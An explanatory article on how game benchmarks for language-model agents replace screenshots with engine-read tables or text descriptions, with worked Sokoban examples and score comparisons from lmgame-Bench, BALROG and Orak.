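# Converting Game Screens into Tables or Text to Evaluate Language-Model Agents

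## What does it mean to turn a game screen into a table or text?

A language model is a program that reads and writes text. Researchers often test these models on games because games have fixed rules, have built-in scoring and take many moves to finish. But most video games present their information as images. A text-only model cannot process images, and a vision-language model (VLM), which accepts both images and text, may misread them. Many benchmarks therefore replace or supplement the screen with a table of object positions, the extracted dialogue, or a written description of what is visible. This changes the task, because a model that reads "Box at (2,3)" no longer has to find the box on the screen, so its score does not measure whether it could.

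### The loop, the harness and the state

A model playing a game receives an observation and chooses an action, the game program works out the result, and the model receives the next observation. A model in this loop is called an agent. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of six games, uses a fairly typical version of the loop. The opening prompt gives the rules and a list of actions with a short description of each. The model then answers every observation with one action in words. If the answer is not a valid action, the software reports this to the model and plays a default move, such as a step north. The prompt includes the last 16 observations. Other designs leave out past states and actions. By default, *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 118 arcade-style games, shows the model only the current step.

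The harness is the software around the model that prepares its input, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. The most relevant part of the harness here is the perception module, which turns the game into a table or text. In *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) combine a perception module with separate memory and reasoning modules, and switch modules on and off to see what each contributes.

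Game state is everything the game program stores about the current position, whether or not it is on the screen. An observation is what the agent receives at one step. In chess, the board shows nearly all of the state, but it doesn't show whether a player still has the right to castle. The screen and the state differ more often in the Atari version of Ms. Pac-Man because the ghosts blink, so some frames show no ghosts even though the console's memory still holds their positions.

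A little notation keeps these things separate.

- *s* is the state.
- *R(s)* is the rendered screen, the picture that the game draws from the state.
- *T(s)* is an engine-read table, a list of objects and positions that the harness copies from the game's program or memory.
- *D(R(s))* is a model-written description, a table or text that a VLM produces by looking at the screenshot.

*T* takes the state as its input, while *D* takes only the picture, so *T* can include information that the screen never showed. Suppose a ghost has blinked off in two states and stands in a different corridor in each, but the screens are otherwise identical, so that *R(s₁)* = *R(s₂)*. A table read from the engine can list the ghost in the correct corridor both times, but a VLM cannot tell the two pictures apart. The VLM may also misread what the screen does show, for instance by miscounting columns or taking a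 wall for a box.

A VLM's description can include things that are not in the current screenshot. The VLM may add facts about the game from its training data, such as that a brick marked "?" in Super Mario Bros. may hold a mushroom. If the harness also supplies earlier screenshots, the description can still mention a ghost that was visible a moment ago. Neither source gives the VLM access to the game's internal state, because general knowledge of a game only supports a guess about the present position, and earlier screenshots show only what was on screen.

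*T(s)* is not the whole state either. A programmer chose which variables to include, and may have left out things that anyone looking at the screen would notice. The picture can also omit information. *Agentick* (Berseth, 2026), a suite of 37 grid-world tasks, produces five observations from every state: a character grid, sentences, a structured dictionary, a picture drawn at a slant, and raw arrays of numbers. Berseth warns that the five do not all contain the same information, because one tile can hide another in the slanted picture.

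Not every paper distinguishes state from observation. *lmgame-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of six well-known video games, sets the difference aside as outside its main focus. This does no harm for a puzzle whose screen shows the whole position, but in a game with hidden information it leaves unclear whether the model received more information than a player would get from the screen.

### Three sources of text

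A model's text input can come from the game itself, from the engine that renders the screen, or from a vision-language model that describes the screen.

Some games are already textual or symbolic. TextWorld, one of the games in BALROG, consists of typed commands and written replies, so there is nothing to convert. NetHack, a dungeon game for text terminals, draws its map with letters and punctuation marks, so its *R(s)* is already a grid of characters. The games in GVGAI-LLM come from an engine that encodes levels as ASCII, the plain characters of a keyboard. Li and colleagues give the model that grid along with a legend, the rules and the position of the player's figure. A translator module turns the rules from a game-description language into English sentences. New symbols can appear during play, for example when the figure picks up a key and a different symbol is used for a figure with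 a key, and the model has to work out from the rules what the new symbol implies.

Other games draw their screens from an orderly data structure. Sokoban, Tetris, 2048 and Candy Crush all store their board as a grid. The text mode of Zhang and colleagues' harness reads that grid from the game's backend and gives the model a table with entries such as "Box at (2,3)" and "Wall at (4,5)". The same method works in Minecraft, where a programming interface called Mineflayer exposes a character's condition and the creatures and objects nearby, and a harness can summarise these in a prompt. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Game Agents* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) classes such inputs as "symbolic" observations, between natively textual and visual ones. The method requires the source code, an interface for modifying the game, or an emulator that exposes its memory, and many commercial games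 offer none of these.

In the vision mode of the same harness, Zhang and colleagues give a VLM only the rendered image, which it converts into a textual description. The harness first draws grid lines and coordinate labels on the image so that the VLM has less counting to do. Hu and colleagues describe an older variant, in which an object detector or an image encoder such as CLIP (a network that matches pictures with phrases) supplies a caption or a list of visible objects for the prompt. Zhang and colleagues also have a combined mode that supplies both the labelled image and the backend's text, which in the notation above is *R(s)*, slightly modified, plus *T(s)*.

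Which source a benchmark uses is not always obvious, even to specialists. Li and colleagues describe the perception module of lmgame-Bench as converting visual inputs into symbols, and contrast it with native output from an engine. According to lmgame-Bench, the module reads the grid games from their backends and uses a model only for games with more complex graphics. The source determines whether perception errors could have entered the text, and it can differ between games in the same benchmark.

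### One Sokoban board, written four ways

Sokoban is a warehouse puzzle in which the player moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right, and must get every box onto a target. *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that the player may push exactly one adjacent box, and only when the cell behind the box is free. The player cannot pull a box or walk through a wall or a box, and an invalid move changes nothing. A box pushed into a corner therefore stays there, and if the corner is not a target, the puzzle is lost. *SokoBench* (2026) notes that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, meaning that no one knows a fast general method for solving it.

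Here is a five-by-five board as a character grid. The symbols follow a prompt in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025): "#" is a wall, "_" is empty floor, "P" is the player, "X" is a box and "O" is a target.

```
#####
#__O#
#_#X#
#P__#
#####
```

The solution is Right, Right, Up. The player walks along the bottom row until it stands under the box, then pushes the box up onto the target. The moves Up, Up, Right, Right, Down make the board unsolvable, because the player goes around by the top and pushes the box into the bottom-right corner, where it gets stuck.

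The same board as a coordinate list looks like this:

```
The board has 5 rows and 5 columns, with walls along the edge.
Positions are (row, column), counting from (0,0) at the top left.
Player at (3,1)
Box at (2,3)
Target at (1,3)
Wall at (2,2)
```

As a structured record, in a notation that programs exchange with one another:

```
{"rows": 5, "columns": 5, "edge": "wall",
 "player": [3, 1], "boxes": [[2, 3]],
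 "targets": [[1, 3]], "inner_walls": [[2, 2]]}
```

And as a sentence:

> You are in the bottom-left corner of a small walled room with a pillar in the middle. A box is against the right-hand wall, level with the pillar, and its target is the square just above it.

In the character grid, a person can see at once that the bottom row is open, the pillar blocks the middle and the box is one wrong move from a corner. A language model has a harder time because it receives the grid as one long string. The cell to the right of the player is the next character, but the cell above is six characters back (five cells and a line break), and models usually read text in chunks that may combine several characters. The grid also has room for only one character per cell, so a box on a target needs its own symbol. Designers choose different symbols for this. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*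 uses a square-root sign, while *VAGEN* (2025) uses an asterisk. The letters vary too. In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* the box is "B", the goal "C", the floor "D" and the wall "E", so the grid has to come with a legend.

The coordinate list gives exact positions, so the reader can check alignment by subtraction. The box and target are both in column 3, one row apart, so the player must stand at (3,3) and push up once. The reader has to infer whether (3,3) is free, because the list has no entry for that cell. *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which presents the same maze as an image, a character table and coordinates, cites compactness and not having to list empty cells as advantages of coordinates. Compactness also depends on how the designer lists the walls. Giving every wall cell its own entry would take 17 lines on this board,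 compared with three for everything else.

Coordinates are also ambiguous without a stated convention. Here the box is at (2,3), which means row 2, column 3, counting from zero. A model that takes the column first will look for the box in the empty cell to the right of the player, and a model that counts from one will look in a different empty cell, in the top row of the room. Under the spreadsheet-style labels that the maze paper also uses, where a1 is the top-left corner, the box is at d3.

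The structured record holds the same facts as the list, under fixed names. This makes it easy to find or count all the boxes, and ordinary software can check the record or convert it back into a grid. A designer can also easily add fields, such as the legal moves or the distance from the box to the target, but these give the player information it would otherwise have to work out itself.

The sentence emphasizes relations. From "just above it", a model can almost read off the final push without arithmetic or counting. But it is the only one of the four forms from which nobody could redraw the board, because "small" doesn't specify the size of the room, and so the number of steps to the right is unknown. A longer sentence could include that information. Sentences can also describe the board from the agent's position. Some descriptions in BALROG do this, for example by giving the number of steps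 to a wall ahead and to another on the left. This suits decisions about the next step, but the model has to keep track of the overall map itself. Designers can also combine forms. The prompt that supplied the symbols for this example gives both the grid and the coordinates.

All four versions above are correct, as they would be if code had produced them from the engine. But a VLM writing the coordinate list from a screenshot might put the target at (3,3), one cell below the box instead of one above. A model that reasons perfectly from this list will go around to the top of the box, push it down and wedge it in the corner. This is a perception error, a mistake about what is on the screen, as distinct from a bad choice based on a correct reading. The game's score is the same for both, because the box ends up in the corner either way. A table that code reads from the engine prevents this mistake,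 unless the code has a bug. In Sokoban, such a table adds only accuracy, because the picture already shows the complete position. In Ms. Pac-Man, a table read from memory can also include a ghost that the screenshot doesn't show.

### From Atari memory to the NetHack wrapper

These techniques predate their use with language models. They come from reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial, error and reward, and where researchers had reasons to train agents without making them learn to interpret images. An Atari 2600 keeps its working memory in 128 bytes, which the standard research emulator exposes, and in 2016 Sygnowski and Michalewski trained agents on those raw bytes. The bytes mix positions with clocks and score displays, and sometimes pack several facts into one, so in 2019 Anand and colleagues released AtariARI, which labels where in memory certain facts are stored. In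 *OCAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) extended this to complete object lists, with a category, position, size and colour for each object. To decode the memory, they had people and programs play the games, correlated the objects on the screen with each of the 128 bytes, and altered bytes to see what changed in the picture. OCAtari can also build its list from the frame alone, by filtering colours and using prior knowledge of where objects tend to appear. This allows a comparison between *T(s)* and a hand-coded method similar to *D(R(s))*, and the two mostly agree. On seven games, the lists from memory reached an average F1 score of 93.9 (the measure penalises both missed and surplus objects, and 100 is perfect). The lowest score was 87.4, for Ms. Pac-Man, where ghosts blink and objects overlap, and where the memory method deliberately keeps tracking what the frame does not show.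 Reading memory was also about 50 times faster, which is a large advantage when an agent trains on millions of frames.

An early example of turning a game screen into sentences is *Language is Power* (Schwartz, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2019), which used ViZDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom that supplies a map of the labelled objects in view along with the picture. The researchers divided the screen into patches, counted the objects in each and wrote a sentence per patch, picking at random among ten sentence generators so that the same scene could be described in different words. A small text-classification network, very different from a modern language model, processed the sentences. The agents that received text still earned more reward than those that received pictures in most of the scenarios, even though the sentences contained nothing beyond the labelled map. For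 NetHack, *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) made the game into a reinforcement-learning environment. Its default observation has ten components, according to *diff History for Neural Language Agents* (2023). In 2023, Goodger and colleagues published a language wrapper that translates the non-verbal components into English and converts actions between English and the game's commands; it needs access to the full observation. A year later, Paglieri and colleagues used this wrapper with language models, together with existing wrappers for two other reinforcement-learning games, BabyAI and Crafter, and added a character map for NetHack. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) still uses the wrapper to give a language model English descriptions and an ASCII map in place of the game's low-level data.

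## Why do benchmark designers replace the screen?

Designers of language-model benchmarks replace the screen mainly because many models that see only the screen play no better than a program that picks its moves at random. Evaluators can learn very little about those models from their scores. Earlier reinforcement-learning researchers replaced the screen mainly to speed up training.

### Scores near the random baseline

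In Candy Crush, the player swaps neighbouring sweets to line up matching ones, and *lmgame-Bench* counts the sweets cleared in 50 moves. From screenshots alone, GPT-4.1 cleared 101 and o4-mini cleared 110.7. Random moves, the baseline, cleared 116.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 51.5 between games. The benchmark averages most models over three games, and an average of three games that vary this much has a standard error of about 30 (51.5/√3). The scores are therefore too close to tell which model plays better, or whether either plays better than chance.

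In Sokoban, seven of the ten models that could take images got no boxes onto targets, the same as random play, so their scores don't show which of the seven is better.

lmgame-Bench changes the input to raise very low scores while keeping the original games, which their makers had tuned to challenge people. Smaller boards or easier levels could also raise scores, but they would change the games.

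### Planning ability behind a misread board

A misread board and a bad plan can lead to the same score, as in the Sokoban example above, so a designer who wants to study planning has a reason to remove the need to read the screen. In NYU Tandon's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge*, an item about livestreams of Gemini and Claude playing Pokémon, the NYU games and AI researcher Julian Togelius says a language model's first challenge is understanding what is on the screen. The conference slides for *lmgame-Bench* report that Gemini repeatedly failed to work out even simple boards from images.

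In *Are Large Vision Language Models Good Game Players?*, Wang, Zhuang and Wu (2025) tested how well models read a board separately from how well they played. They showed models randomly generated boards and asked them to transcribe each one as a grid of numbers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most accurate model on five of the six games, got 99.2% of cells right in Reversi, 74.2% in Gomoku (five in a row on a 15-by-15 board) and 55.4% in chess. GPT-4o got 19.5% in Reversi, where random guessing gets 33.3%. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4o often replied that it could not parse the image, and some other models produced grids of the wrong size, so the low figures include refusals and malformed answers as well as misreadings. The models date from 2024, and the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

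Designers gain much less from replacing the screen in games where models can already read it well enough to make decisions. *VS-Bench* (2025), which tests VLMs in multiplayer games, collected 400 labelled samples from actual play in each game and asked models about object positions, orientations and game status. It found their perception adequate for the decisions that followed.

Misreading the screen may also hide a model's skill at strategy. *VS-Bench* doesn't settle whether it does, but a later comparison of 13 models provides a little evidence. In *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (2026), a VLM writes one program to extract the game state from the screen, then another to play. The rank correlation between the two abilities was weak (0.340, p = 0.255), and the paper concludes that they are largely independent. Thirteen models are too few to establish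 that, since a moderate correlation would often miss significance in so small a group. But one model ranked last at reading the screen and sixth at strategy, and a ranking by screen-only play could easily undervalue such a model.

Other models play poorly even when text replaces the picture. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) tested two sizes of Qwen3-VL, an openly available VLM, on chess positions given either as pictures or in FEN, the standard one-line notation. Without further training, both did worse than picking legal moves at random in either format.

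### How small reading errors add up

If a model reads each cell correctly with probability *p*, and errors in different cells are independent, it reads all *n* cells correctly with probability *pⁿ*. A chessboard has 64 cells, and a standard Tetris board has 200.

| Board | 95% per cell | 99% per cell | 99.9% per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cells (the Sokoban example) | 28% | 78% | 98% |
| 64 cells (chess) | 4% | 53% | 94% |
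| 200 cells (Tetris) | under 0.01% | 13% | 82% |

A model that reads each cell with 99% accuracy reads a chessboard perfectly only about 53% of the time and a Tetris board about 13% of the time. It misreads few cells on average, 0.64 per chessboard and 2 per Tetris board, but a single misread cell can make it fail a Sokoban level. To read 95% of chessboards perfectly, a model would need to get about 99.92% of cells right.

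A model also has to read the screen many times during a game. If it reads each screenshot independently, its chance of reading 20 chessboards in a row perfectly is below three in a million. A model that misreads one screenshot may recover by reading the next one correctly, so this figure overstates the problem. In Sokoban, however, it often can't recover, because a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out.

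The formula assumes independent errors, which is close to true for some systems. *R-CNN-Based Chess Position Recognition* (2026) describes a dedicated chess-recognition system, not a VLM, that read 99.57% of squares correctly. At that accuracy, the formula predicts that 75.9% of boards will be perfect, and the system achieved 76.61%. Chesscog, an older system the paper uses for comparison, averaged 0.15 wrong squares per board. Independent errors at that rate would leave about 86% of boards perfect, but Chesscog reached 93.86% because its errors cluster on a few boards. Most boards have no errors, and the rest average about 2.4 each.

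VLM errors also seem to cluster, in a more troublesome way. *Seeing Without Understanding*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, found that when VLMs misread a game board, they tend to shift neighbouring pieces in the same direction. The effect on play depends on how much of the board shifts. If the model reads the entire Sokoban board as one column further right, the solution is still Right, Right, Up, because Sokoban moves are directions. If it shifts only the part with the target, it will push the box to the wrong place. In a game such as chess, where moves are written as squares, even a uniform shift makes the answer wrong.

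A miscount has a similar effect, because a model that drops a row will put everything below it in the wrong place. Wang and colleagues saw models return 15-by-16 grids for the 15-by-15 Gomoku board. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested five VLMs from early 2025 on counting the rows and columns or lines of chess, Go, Sudoku and xiangqi boards, and the models were right 2.26% of the time on average. The test was harsh because its designers wanted to catch models that answer from what they remember about familiar objects instead of looking. Still, when many wrong cells come from one mistake like this, the percentage of correct cells is a poor guide to how many boards are usable.

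A model can also misread an image and still answer correctly. *Do You See Me* (Kanade and Ganu, 2026) reports a preliminary analysis in which 29% of a leading model's correct answers contained perception errors. The questions were visual reasoning problems, not game moves, but the same thing can happen on a board. In the five-by-five Sokoban example, a model that mistakes an outer wall cell for floor may still find the right three moves. So *pⁿ*, which estimates how often a model reads the whole board correctly, can underestimate how often it chooses good moves.

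### Text-only models and the cost of images

Three of the 13 models in *lmgame-Bench* (DeepSeek-R1, o1-mini and Grok 3 mini) did not accept images in the tested setup, so their entries without the harness are blank. With the harness, Grok 3 mini had the second-best Sokoban result, getting 5.7 boxes onto targets compared with o3's 8.0. A screen-only version of the benchmark would have left it out. The team still excluded text-only models from Super Mario Bros., even with the harness, because they considered vision essential there.

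Wang and colleagues describe four earlier benchmarks, SmartPlay, GAMA-Bench, GTBench and GameBench, all from 2023 and 2024, as focusing on text-only models and turning all game states into text. Such benchmarks can test any language model, but their scores don't measure visual perception.

Cost is a weaker reason, at least here. A VLM typically splits an image into patches and processes them as tokens, the units in which language models also handle text. A screenshot commonly takes hundreds or thousands of tokens, whereas the five-by-five character grid takes a few dozen. Resending the last 16 observations with every move multiplies the difference. Text saves less on a large board if the table lists every wall, and it saves nothing if a VLM writes the description, because that VLM has to process the image anyway. The lmgame-Bench team complain instead about the cost of the long, repetitive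 chains of reasoning that models produce turn after turn. High costs limited o1 and o3 to a single run each in most games. For models that reason at length before every move, the saving on images is probably minor.

### How lmgame-Bench replaces the screen

lmgame-Bench consists of Sokoban, Tetris, 2048, Candy Crush, the platform game Super Mario Bros. and the courtroom story Ace Attorney. Its 13 models date from September 2024 to May 2025, so none of the scores below describes a current model.

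The harness has the same three modules as Zhang and colleagues' harness, for perception, memory and reasoning, and each can be switched on or off. The memory module stores recent states and actions and adds a reflection, a short comment on what the last move achieved and what to avoid. The reasoning module controls whether the model works through a long chain of thought before it answers. In the 2025 version of the paper, the harness mainly compensates for models' weaknesses, so that they score above random play and their scores distinguish them from one another. The abstract of the 2026 version, published at the ICLR conference, describes *lmgame-Bench* as a set of modules for probing distinct abilities. Probing distinct abilities is more demanding because it requires changing one module at a time.

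For Sokoban, Tetris, 2048 and Candy Crush, the slides for *lmgame-Bench* show engine-read tables in two formats, a character table and a list of objects with their positions. What an entry contains depends on the game: in Sokoban it is the kind of object, in 2048 the number on the tile. (In Super Mario Bros. and Ace Attorney, o3 describes the visual elements instead.) A 2048 board from the appendix of *lmgame-Bench* looks like this as a character table, with dots for empty cells:

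```
  2   16    4    4
  8   32   16    4
256   16    4    2
  2    8    .    .
```

In 2048, every move slides all the tiles in one direction, equal tiles that collide merge into one of double the value, and a new 2 or 4 then appears in an empty cell. GPT-4o moved left. The two 4s in the top row merged, and a 2 appeared in the bottom-right corner:

```
  2   16    8    .
  8   32   16    4
256   16    4    2
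  2    8    .    2
```

The memory module then prompted GPT-4o to reflect on the move. GPT-4o wrote that the move had failed to create merges and that the 256 remained safe in a corner. Both claims are false, since the top row contains the merged 8 and the 256 is one cell above the corner. The paper prints this exchange to show that GPT-4o's reflections are shallower than o3's, but it also illustrates a limit of conversion, which is that the model can still misread a correct table.

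### From 40% to 86.7%

Excluding text-only models, 40% of runs failed to beat random play without the harness, and 13.3% failed with it. These percentages come from the published averages for ten models in six games. Of the 60 model-game pairs, 24 failed to beat the random average without the harness and eight failed with it. A tie, such as zero boxes in Sokoban, counts as a failure.

| Game | Failures without harness (of 10) | Failures with harness (of 10) |
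|---|---|---|
| Candy Crush | 8 | 1 |
| Sokoban | 7 | 4 |
| 2048 | 5 | 0 |
| Ace Attorney | 3 | 2 |
| Super Mario Bros. | 1 | 1 |
| Tetris | 0 | 0 |

Twelve of the 16 pairs that account for the improvement are in Candy Crush and 2048. The threshold is also low. Llama 4 Maverick's score of 10.3 in Tetris with the harness counts as a success because random play scored 10.2. A stricter test compared each model's score with and without the harness. The average gain was statistically significant in five games, but not in Super Mario Bros. The team calls these results preliminary because it could do only a few runs.

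The rise cannot be attributed to the table alone, because the harnessed condition switches on perception and memory together. A model that previously saw one screenshot now receives an exact board, a record of recent moves and a written reflection. The reflection may not be the model's own. According to lmgame-Bench, o3 writes the reflections in the memory module, which would mean that GPT-4o played with advice from the strongest model in the test. But Zhang and colleagues, who report the same scores for the four grid games, describe the process as self-evaluation.

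A summary of the ICLR version of *lmgame-Bench* gives the same two percentages, but some individual scores differ. With the harness, o3 scores 2,267 instead of 3,445 in Super Mario Bros. and 11.3 instead of 16 in Ace Attorney, perhaps because an average replaced a single run. The ICLR version also adds human averages. People averaged 353.3 in Tetris, compared with 42 for o3 with the harness, but their 2048 average of 115.5 was below o4-mini's 120.6.

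### The effect of the table alone

To separate the effects of the two modules, the team ran an ablation, a comparison that adds or removes one component at a time. They tested six models with neither module, with only memory, with only the table read from the game engine, and with both. The Sokoban score is the number of boxes pushed onto targets before the first deadlock, averaged over three runs.

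| Sokoban | Neither | Memory only | Table only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The table multiplied o4-mini's score by four and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by six, while memory alone added nothing. This is good evidence that both models could plan but had been misreading the screen. Gemini scored lower with the table and memory together than with the table alone, but its table-only scores varied too much (standard deviation 2.0) to show that memory hurt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained little from the table until it also had memory.

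GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick stayed at zero throughout, so a correct board was not enough for them. The score doesn't measure how close they came to delivering a first box. *Seeing Without Understanding* similarly found that VLMs failed to apply a game's rules correctly even when they had read the board perfectly. *Denser Input, Worse Agent*, also from ICML 2026, divides VLMs' difficulty with spatial tasks into two parts. They make perception errors, especially about which way objects face, and their beliefs about a scene drift from turn to turn. Text-only models' beliefs drift at a comparable rate, so replacing the screen with a table addresses only the perception problem.

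The pattern is different in 2048, and the scoring rule helps explain why. The benchmark adds up the values of all merged tiles and reports ten times the base-2 logarithm of the total, so ten extra points mean the total has doubled. The game stops after ten consecutive turns that leave the board unchanged, so a model that keeps trying to slide tiles in a blocked direction ends its game early.

| 2048 | Neither | Memory only | Table only | Both |
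|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 97.6 | 115.1 | 117.0 | 120.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120.5 | 118.0 | 117.4 | 117.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114.2 | 107.1 | 115.3 | 113.3 |
| GPT-4o | 70.4 | 107.0 | 73.3 | 106.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.8 | 102.5 | 66.3 | 108.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.6 | 98.1 | 73.7 | 106.0 |
| Random play | 100.4 | | | |

The three weakest models scored far below random play from the screenshot, and memory brought them near it but the table did not. For Llama 4 Maverick, its screenshot score of 44.6 corresponds to a merged total of about 22. The table raises this to about 165 and memory raises it to about 900, compared with about 1,050 for random play. Zhang and colleagues explain that models which don't reason at length before answering tend to repeat invalid moves. A random player rarely picks the same blocked direction ten times in a row, but a model that sees an unchanged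 board and has no record of its last attempt may. A note that the last move changed nothing helps such a model, whereas an exact table of the board does not. If o3 wrote the note, part of the gain is due to o3. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were already above random play from the screenshot, and neither module made a clear difference to them.

Zhang and colleagues extend the ablation to Tetris and Candy Crush. In Tetris, o4-mini scored 15.0 with neither module, 38.0 with the table alone and 25.3 with both the table and memory, although its runs varied widely. In Candy Crush, o4-mini cleared 110.7 sweets with neither module, 202.3 with memory alone, 32 with the table alone and 487.3 with both. Taken at face value, the table lowered the Candy Crush score when used alone but raised it by 285 sweets when added to memory.

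## How much do scores change when the same game is given as text, as an image or as both?

Switching the input from text to images can reduce a model's score to zero or barely change it. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 81.4 out of 100 in the farming game Stardew Valley with text and zero with screenshots. In a November 2026 test, GPT-6.1 solved 85.3% of Sokoban levels from text and 81.3% from images, a difference that could be due to chance.

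Two easily confused experiments produce figures like these. A replacement test replaces the text with a screenshot (*T(s)* versus *R(s)* in the earlier notation), so the model has to read the screen to play. An addition test adds a screenshot to the text (*T(s)* versus *T(s)* plus *R(s)*). A model that can't read the screen at all will fail a replacement test, but it can do well in an addition test by ignoring the screenshot.

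### Text, image and both in Orak

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran both tests on the same models in *Orak*, a benchmark of 12 well-known video games that normally gives models text. They picked five games whose text contains only information that a player could get from the screenshot: the fighting game Street Fighter III, Super Mario, Stardew Valley, 2048 and Baba Is You, a puzzle in which the player changes the rules by pushing words around. Scores are percentages of the maximum, averaged over 3 to 20 runs, and the figure after ± shows how much the runs varied.

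| Model and input | Stardew Valley | Baba Is You | Super Mario | 2048 | Street Fighter III |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, text | 81.4 ± 4.8 | 20.0 ± 0.0 | 34.1 ± 14.1 | 5.6 ± 1.5 | 29.7 ± 14.3 |
| GPT-4o, image | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 6.7 ± 11.5 | 27.1 ± 13.7 | 1.8 ± 1.1 | 23.7 ± 15.9 |
| GPT-4o, both | 41.9 ± 22.1 | 20.0 ± 0.0 | 27.1 ± 10.2 | 5.4 ± 4.5 | 24.3 ± 14.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 59.2 ± 10.1 | 73.3 ± 46.2 | 38.0 ± 13.4 | 5.1 ± 2.5 | 13.3 ± 11.5 |
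| Gemini 2.5 Pro, image | 7.6 ± 9.0 | 20.0 ± 0.0 | 28.5 ± 10.7 | 5.5 ± 2.4 | 16.7 ± 11.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, both | 60.0 ± 6.0 | 86.7 ± 23.1 | 40.9 ± 9.6 | 3.1 ± 2.6 | 20.0 ± 10.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, text | 53.6 ± 20.9 | 46.7 ± 46.2 | 28.7 ± 13.2 | 5.3 ± 2.7 | 16.7 ± 11.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, image | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 20.0 ± 0.0 | 25.6 ± 6.4 | 8.4 ± 4.0 | 23.3 ± 11.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both | 49.8 ± 1.0 | 20.0 ± 0.0 | 22.6 ± 6.3 | 6.7 ± 0.9 | 33.3 ± 5.8 |

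The team also tested two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5-VL, for a total of five models. Across the 25 model-game pairs, the image score was lower than the text score in 16 and higher in eight, and both scores were zero in one.

Whether scores rose or fell depended mostly on the game. Replacing text with the screenshot cut the five models' average score from 41.9 to 1.5 in Stardew Valley, from 34.7 to 12.0 in Baba Is You and from 31.8 to 26.4 in Super Mario. The average rose from 15.3 to 20.1 in Street Fighter III and stayed at 3.3 in 2048. GPT-4o was the only model that scored lower with screenshots in either of the last two games.

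The scoring in Stardew Valley probably made the drop there steeper. The score is the profit from crops over the first 13 days of the game. To make a profit, the player has to buy seeds, till the soil, water the plants, harvest the crops and sell them. A model that keeps failing at any one of these steps earns nothing, however well it does the others.

Screenshots of Street Fighter III can give a model information that Orak's text leaves out, so the gains in that game don't show that models read pictures better than text. Park and colleagues chose games where the screen shows everything in the text. For Street Fighter III, the text lists such things as health, remaining time and the distance between the fighters, but they point out that other visual details of a fight are hard to put into words. Screenshots are less convenient for a model than text, but they include those details.

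2048 is a cleaner comparison, since a four-by-four grid of numbers holds the same information as text or as an image. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 5.3 from text (with a spread of 2.7) and 8.4 from images (with a spread of 4.0), so the difference may well be noise. All the scores are also so close to zero that misreading a tile could not have lowered them much.

The large differences in the Baba Is You scores rest on very few games. Gemini's 73.3 ± 46.2 from text matches three runs of 100, 100 and 20, meaning two clears and partial credit for a failure. Its 86.7 ± 23.1 with both inputs matches 100, 100 and 60. So the drop from 73.3 with text to 20.0 with images means that Gemini cleared the level in two of three text runs and in none of the image runs. The rise to 86.7 with both inputs means only that its one failed run got further.

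The form of the input also changed which model came first. In Stardew Valley, GPT-4o led comfortably when given text, with Gemini second and Claude third. With both text and image, Gemini led with 60.0, followed by Claude with 49.8 and GPT-4o with 41.9. GPT-4o's scores varied too much between runs in that condition to be sure of its exact place, but it clearly lost its lead.

At least one cell in the table seems to be a copying error. Claude's Super Mario score from text is 28.7 ± 13.2 in this table but 31.7 ± 8.2 in Orak's main results, where 28.7 ± 13.2 is DeepSeek-R1's score. Whichever figure is right, Claude did slightly worse from images than from text.

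### Adding an image to text

Park and colleagues tested six more games with text alone and with text plus a screenshot. They left out the image-only condition because the text for these games includes information that isn't on the screen. Including the first five games, there are 55 model-game pairs. Adding the screenshot lowered the score in 25 pairs, raised it in 17 and left it unchanged in 13, though many of the changes are tiny. With the screenshot, GPT-4o did worse in eight of 11 games and better in one, while Claude did worse in five and better in five.

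The clearest loss was GPT-4o's in the courtroom game Ace Attorney, where adding the image to the text lowered its score from 85.3 to 53.5, with spreads below 2 in both conditions. A poor choice of harness had about as large an effect. On text alone, the score ranged from 49.9 to 85.3 depending on whether the harness prompted the model to reflect on past moves, plan ahead, do both or do neither.

The scores for the card game Slay the Spire are less trustworthy. GPT-4o has the same mean and spread with and without the image, and Gemini's score with both inputs is identical to GPT-5's text score in the main results, even though GPT-5 isn't part of this comparison.

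BALROG, by Paglieri and colleagues, earlier tested adding an image to text, though its 2024 results are now mainly of historical interest. Its vision-language format kept the written description and added one image of the current position. The rest of the history stayed in text because processing more images would have cost too much. The figures after ± are standard errors.

| Model | Text (%) | Text and image (%) | Change (points) |
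|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.6 ± 1.9 | 35.5 ± 2.0 | +2.8 |
| GPT-4o | 32.3 ± 1.5 | 22.6 ± 1.4 | −9.8 |
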